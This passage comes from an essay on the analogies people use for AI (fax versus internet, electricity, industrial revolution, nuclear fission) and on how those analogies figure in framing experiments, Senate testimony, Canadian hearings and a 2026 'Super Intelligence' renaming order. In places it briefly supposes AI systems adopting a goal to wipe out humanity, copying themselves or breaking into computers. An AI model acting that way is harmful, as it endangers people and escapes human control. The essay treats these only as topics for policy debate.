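The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. If the public had simply failed to notice recent progress, the groups should also have disagreed about what AI can do now. More demonstrations of today's models might therefore do little to close the gap, but an analogy that changed expectations about speed could matter a good deal.

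Anthropic's staff see research before the public does, but they could still be wrong. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and many of the staff would profit from that progress. The outside experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for AGI than the staff gave for a great discovery. The two forecasts are compatible, because AI could make one great discovery long before it met the panel's strict definition of AGI.

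The distinction between narrow and general AI also affects how people might interpret this question. In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, a narrow system. Some people might count that as AI making a Nobel-level discovery, while others might expect an AI to choose the problem and solve it unaided. Such differences could explain part of the gap between 91% and 39%, though probably not most of it.

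### How to test the fax comparison

None of these experiments compared AI to the fax machine and the internet, electricity, the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. They therefore don't show whether the fax comparison makes people expect more from general AI, or what other effects it has.

A good test would randomly assign people to at least three groups. One would read that general AI is to narrow AI as the internet was to the fax machine. Another would read a plain statement that general AI will do many more kinds of work than narrow AI. The third would read neither. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of the analogy itself, which the FrameWorks Institute's design couldn't isolate. More groups could read about electricity or nuclear weapons.

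The plain statement used as a control would need careful wording. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people how severe different descriptions made crime seem, the average ratings out of 100 were 58 for "problem", 78 for "virus" and 80 for "beast". A statement about AI would have the same weakness as a control if it were duller than the analogy. Researchers could reduce this weakness by asking other people to rate several versions beforehand, then choosing one about as vivid as the analogy.

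Participants should then answer separate questions about scope, size, speed and kind. For example, how many of ten listed jobs will general AI be able to do, how much will it change incomes, in what year will most firms use it, and is it still a tool? The fax comparison is clearest about scope, so it should mainly raise the number of jobs participants give. If they also give earlier dates, they are reading a claim about speed into an analogy that doesn't contain one.

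Researchers should look at the spread of answers as well as the average. A vague analogy might lead some people to expect change within two years and others to expect it in thirty, which could leave the average unchanged. Asking people to explain the comparison in their own words would also help, since some may think it means that AI will be a communications network. Many younger adults have never sent a fax, so the fax machine half of the analogy may mean very little to them.

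The dispute over neighbourhood watch programmes shows why researchers should decide how to classify answers before they collect any. They would also need a large sample. On a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point difference requires roughly 120 people in each group, and the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, which seems more realistic given the later crime experiments, requires nearly 1,600.

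## How officials and lawmakers use the analogies

Officials hear many comparisons, often from people who want a particular law, and they also use comparisons to defend decisions they have already made. This makes it harder to tell whether an analogy changed a policy or only helped win support for it than to measure an analogy's effect in a framing experiment, where participants read one comparison chosen by a researcher.

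### Fifty-five analogies

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, by technology law researcher Matthijs Maas, lists 55 ways people describe AI and what each one brings to officials' attention. The descriptions cover what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it and what side effects it has. Only a handful involve older technologies, and the fax machine isn't among them. Comparing AI to electricity draws attention to its use across industries and its effect on inequality, while comparing it to nuclear weapons draws attention to arms races.

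Maas argues that metaphors can influence policy at five stages:

1. **Invention.** In the early 2000s, calling electric vehicles "computers on wheels" may have helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its electric car.
2. **Research on effects.** Legal scholars engaged more with software once people compared code to legal text.
3. **The agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines succeeded partly by stressing the injuries these weapons cause. The same approach has done less against "killer robots".
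4. **Policy debate.** Early arguments about nanotechnology drew heavily on asbestos and genetically modified organisms.
5. **Laws and court cases.** People suing the makers of image generators call the models collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others compare a model to an art inspector who only takes measurements, which would make the training lawful.

The terms used for the internet show how a metaphor might affect institutions. "Information superhighway" suggests infrastructure that the government pays for and regulates, while "World Wide Web" suggests something that grew by itself and that nobody can regulate. The US military spoke of "cyberspace" and treated it as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Such a domain needs forces and a commander, and Maas holds that this way of thinking expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported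 the creation of US Cyber Command. The metaphor also affected how lawyers applied the law of war to computer attacks.

The metaphor was not the only influence, though. In 2008 an infected flash drive let a foreign intelligence agency into American military networks, and defence officials later described that breach as a turning point. They might have set up a new command after the breach even if they had used a different metaphor for the internet. Maas's other cases have the same weakness. He also cites the 2011 experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, but its effect shrank or vanished in later studies. His review is convincing on how many analogies are available and what each one emphasises, but less convincing on how much difference they make.

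The policy researcher Kevin Kohler covers fewer cases in more detail, listing how AI resembles and differs from aliens, the brain, the neocortex, climate change, electricity, the industrial revolution and nuclear fission. Some of the differences matter directly to regulators. For example, electricity is the same whichever power station it comes from, but AI models can give different answers, so a patient might sensibly ask a second model for another opinion. Kohler also thinks the industrial revolution is a better guide than electricity to unrest over jobs, because factory electrification mostly replaced one source of mechanical power with another. He concludes that no precedent matches AI closely, and that people who rely on one are likely to be overconfident.

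### Three pictures in the US Senate

American senators heard several of these comparisons in 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, the Berkeley computer scientist told a Judiciary subcommittee in July that general-purpose AI had been the field's stated goal from the start. That autumn, senators also invited experts to a series of meetings called the AI Insight Forums. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* compared AI to electricity and the internet and called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Omaar (2023), an analyst at ITIF, objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which an investor had popularized that spring.

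| Witness | Main comparisons | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Nuclear physics in 1933, and products such as aircraft and medicines | License AI companies, create a new agency, and make companies show that systems meet safety rules before release |
| Ng | Electricity, the internet and electric motors | Regulate uses such as medical devices, and require more openness from companies with many users |
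| Omaar | The Large Hadron Collider and the search for alien life | Set up an institute to define AGI and detect its arrival |

If general AI was always the goal, chess programs and translation systems were steps towards it, and a law that covers only existing products will soon be out of date. Russell illustrated the danger with a story from September 1933. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, gave a speech dismissing the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

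The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong, but Russell chose a case in which the sceptic lost. Herman Kahn's failed prediction of undersea cities would have supported the opposite point. Russell gave more specific evidence when he listed what AI still lacked, including the ability to manage its own activity over long periods. He thought that larger models and more data were unlikely to produce AGI by themselves, and that nobody could predict when the missing abilities would arrive. Three years later, AI agents can work on a project for days, so his advice to prepare early looks sound.

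Russell's proposed rules draw more on ordinary product safety than on the nuclear analogy. Companies must show that an aircraft or a drug is safe before they sell it, and Russell joked that even sandwiches face far more regulation than AI. But he admitted that nobody knew how to write a test to identify the AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe. He therefore proposed minimum requirements, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves or break into other computers.

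Ng used an analogy with electric motors to argue that governments should not follow a recent White House order in judging an AI model's risk by the amount of computing used to train it. A blender might have a 2-horsepower motor and an electric car a 100-horsepower one, but someone could put either motor into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone. Ng argued that it makes more sense to regulate the device and the drone than to regulate motors by their power.

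The motor analogy fits narrow AI well. Engineers have to build a motor into a product before it can do much, just as they have to build an image classifier into a medical scanner, so regulators have a product to inspect. People can often use a general model without that step, and the same model can tutor a student or help a burglar. Ng partly addressed this by proposing stricter rules for services that reach many people. Those rules would cover the popular chatbots but not a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research.

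The electricity analogy could also have supported the opposite policy. Governments license electricians, set wiring standards and regulate power companies as monopolies with duties to the public. A witness who wanted strict control of AI companies could have compared them to power companies. Ng compared AI models to motors instead, and his argument depended mostly on that choice.

Ng also made an argument about extinction that didn't depend on the electricity analogy. He multiplied three rough probabilities for the next hundred years: 1 in 1,000 that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, 1 in 100 that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and 1 in 100 that it gains the means to achieve that goal. The result is 1 in 10 million. It would be 1 in 10,000 if each step were ten times as likely, and Ng himself called the numbers debatable. Still, a critic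 can say which of the three numbers is wrong and why, and neither side can be that specific about the claim that "AI is like electricity".

Omaar compared fears about AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The press had nicknamed the collider a "God machine", but nothing terrible happened. Omaar didn't conclude that officials should ignore the risks of AGI. But the comparison leaves out why physicists were confident. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider could produce, and they hadn't destroyed it. Nobody can point to similar evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

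She modelled her proposed institute on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it and plan whom to tell if a system passed. The parallel is loose, since an AI company knows what it has built, while astronomers can only listen. But such an institute would have been useful in September 2026, when two of the industry's best-known executives announced that AGI had arrived but didn't define it.

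### A "normal technology" in Ottawa

The same disagreement came up in Canada. According to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), the economist Viet Vu told a committee in March that AI was useful but "still a normal technology that can be used badly", and that existing institutions could deal with it. He expected no mass unemployment in the medium term. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, thought there was a good chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economic tasks within a decade or two. He said AI spending was now a larger share of the American economy than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks.

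Senator Jim Quinn said the contrast confused him. Ho replied that AI researchers look at trends in what AI can do, while many economists look at its effects so far, which are still small. As an example of what holds AI back, he said it couldn't write an email about a phone call that it hadn't heard. The witnesses also spoke of different periods, "the medium run" and "a decade or two", so both could be right.

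Ho's comparison with Apollo is about the size of the effort, and large efforts sometimes fail. Vu's comparison didn't lead him to oppose regulation, and he wanted an online safety commissioner and a legal duty of care for social media companies. Ho mostly left the committee with questions, such as how Canada should prepare if people struggle to find work. Vu had more detailed plans for new laws than Ho, even though Vu spoke of "normal technology" and Ho of AI's potential to "outperform humans."

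### How governments describe the size of the change

National leaders tend to use several comparisons at once. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in October 2023 that AI would bring a change as far-reaching as the industrial revolution, electricity or the internet. A week later, in a message to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, King Charles ranked AI with electricity, the splitting of the atom, the World Wide Web and fire.

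These lists give little indication of how large AI's economic effect might be. The internet gave American productivity only a modest, brief boost, whereas the industrial revolution began two centuries of growth. A minister preparing for something like the internet will need very different policies from one preparing for another industrial revolution.

Britain's Government Office for Science did more careful work at the same time. It wrote five scenarios for 2030, which differ in how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies use capable but narrow systems to automate jobs, and the public turns against them. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", one system may have become so general that nobody can test it for every use. In a third, AI falls short of expectations.

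The scenarios treat how general AI becomes separately from how large its effects are, which the speeches don't. Narrow systems could put many people out of work without any step to general AI, and a government would then need plans for retraining and benefits. With a very general system, a government would face the problem of how to test it even before it had replaced many workers.

American officials have used the biggest analogies, such as the industrial revolution, to argue for fewer rules. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance compared AI to the steam engine and warned that too much regulation would prevent a new industrial revolution. In its AI plan that July, the administration promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. In September 2026, President Trump called AI "bigger than the industrial revolution, far bigger than the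 internet", as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports.

Official documents have sometimes instead described AI in terms closer to those governments use for weapons. Trump's June 2026 order on AI and security treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet the same order rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

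### One name for everything

Trump compared AI to the industrial revolution while explaining its new name. On 29 September 2026 he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports and websites. The official reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the field got its name in the 1950s. Trump also told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. His supporters had chosen the name over "Superior Intelligence" by about 65% to 35% in a three-day online poll, Último Segundo's *Especialistas* (2026) reports.

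The order changes no statute and places no duties on private companies, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Arnold & Porter. Trump has gone further in his own posts. In October he called people who keep saying "Artificial Intelligence" the enemy, and in late November he said the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. He didn't say who would have to use it, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes.

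For now the new name has the old definition of AI in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Both a program that scores loan applications and Claude Fable 5.2 meet that definition. The term "artificial intelligence" therefore already obscured the difference between narrow and general systems before the order.

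The order adds a name that already meant something else. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass people at every intellectual activity, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book made "superintelligence" the usual word for the idea, as Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) recounts. In federal documents, the word now also covers loan software.

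Calling AI "Super Intelligence" could cause confusion about bills in Congress. Less than a week before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence, which the House version defines as AI that surpasses people in most fields of thought, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The White House also calls America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services, a product of Super Intelligence, so people could reasonably wonder whether the ban would close it. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* raises a similar problem with a government report on the risks of "super intelligence", which might be about chatbots or about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

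A court would have less trouble, because it would apply the definition in the bill. The risk is greater where a law leaves a term undefined, because judges in many countries then turn to its ordinary meaning, as Maas notes. If officials and companies use "super intelligence" for every kind of AI, that could become its ordinary meaning. By November, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were using the new term on calls with investors, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet still said "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*.

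People also disagree about how the name will affect public opinion. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes it as an attempt to improve the technology's image. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told the German broadcaster DW that it would hurt that image by feeding the fear that AI will make people obsolete. A CNN poll gives him some support, since nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence. But the poll question described that prospect directly, and people may not think of it when they hear a new name for familiar chatbots. The AI pioneer Allen Newell, who at first disliked the name "artificial intelligence", came to think that a field's name ends up meaning whatever the field does. "Super Intelligence" could likewise become a synonym for AI, and researchers would then need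 another word for machines that surpass people.

The order could still make the difference clearer. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of the most advanced systems. If Congress adopted a definition that excluded loan software and spam filters, federal law would for the first time have separate names for something like narrow and general AI. The White House does not have to publish the proposal, and only Congress can change the statute.

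### Which comes first, the analogy or the policy?

Sunak and Vance both compared AI to the industrial revolution. Sunak then announced a government institute to test AI models for dangers, while Vance went on to warn against regulation. Since the same comparison preceded such different policies, it probably didn't lead to either. Officials may choose a policy first and then look for a historical analogy that supports it.

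In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam and whether they used historical analogies only to win public support. In public, they often compared Vietnam to Korea, where the United States had stopped a communist invasion, and to Munich, where Britain and France had given in to Hitler. Khong read declassified records of private meetings and interviewed former officials, and found that the leaders made the same kind of comparison among themselves, where they had less need to persuade voters.

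His best evidence is that Korea helps to explain which option President Johnson chose in 1965. Munich gave officials a reason to fight but no guidance on how. Korea gave them reason to think American troops could succeed, which counted against withdrawal. It also gave them reason for caution, because China had entered that war in 1950 as American forces approached its border. Johnson sent troops but rejected the much heavier bombing of North Vietnam that some of his advisers wanted. The analogy would be unlikely to fit the details of the decision so well if officials had added it afterwards for rhetorical effect.

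Khong makes it hard to believe that analogies are only for show, but his evidence doesn't prove that they shape decisions. Johnson could have feared China without thinking of Korea, and officials also have to persuade one another in private.

Nobody has comparable records for AI policy. The available testimony and speeches are public, so they don't show what officials say to each other in private. Ng was comparing AI to electricity by 2017, six years before his Senate statement, so he didn't invent the comparison to oppose the rules proposed in 2023. But in 2017 he used it to predict how widely AI would spread, and only later drew a lesson about regulation from it. An analogy may therefore shape how someone sees a technology for years without determining what lesson they draw from it.

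### Listing likenesses and differences

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May offered officials a simple defence against misleading analogies. Before looking at history, an official writes down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation. The official then lists how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs.

One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier in New Jersey died of a virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford launched a programme to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, some developed a rare paralysing illness, and no epidemic followed. A list of differences between 1976 and 1918 would have started with the fact that the 1976 virus had not spread beyond one army base.

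The method works best on a specific decision. Suppose a lawmaker who likes the fax comparison has to decide who is liable when a general model gives harmful advice. Such models are known to answer almost any request and to sometimes invent facts. It is unclear how often they invent facts on untested tasks. Many people presume that the models will soon become reliable.

| Likenesses | Differences |
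|---|---|
| Users can find new uses without asking the makers | The internet delivers what people write, while a model writes its own answer |
| A rule for one use will miss the others | The internet handles all data about equally well, while a model's reliability varies from task to task |

In 1991 Congress banned unsolicited advertising by fax. Advertisers moved to email, which the ban didn't cover, and Congress didn't pass a law on email advertising until 2003. That law was weaker than the fax ban. A lawmaker could reasonably conclude from this that rules for general AI shouldn't be tied to one use.

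The first difference matters more for liability. Since 1996, a US law known as Section 230 has protected online services from liability for what their users post. Maas explains that a court might give a chatbot's maker some of that protection if it saw the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but would give none if it saw the chatbot as the author of its answers. The protection exists because someone other than the service wrote the harmful words. That may not be true of a chatbot's answers, so the rule may not suit AI, though the fax comparison makes it tempting to apply it.

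Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new facts would change the decision, as Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had done during the swine flu debate. A lawmaker who presumes that general models will become reliable could set a date and a test in advance, and tighten the rules if the models fail.

Listing differences doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a long memo on why Vietnam was not Korea. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had a clear United Nations mandate, a stable government to fight beside and an open invasion to repel, and that it had none of these in Vietnam. His colleagues rejected the argument, and the first American combat troops landed the following March.
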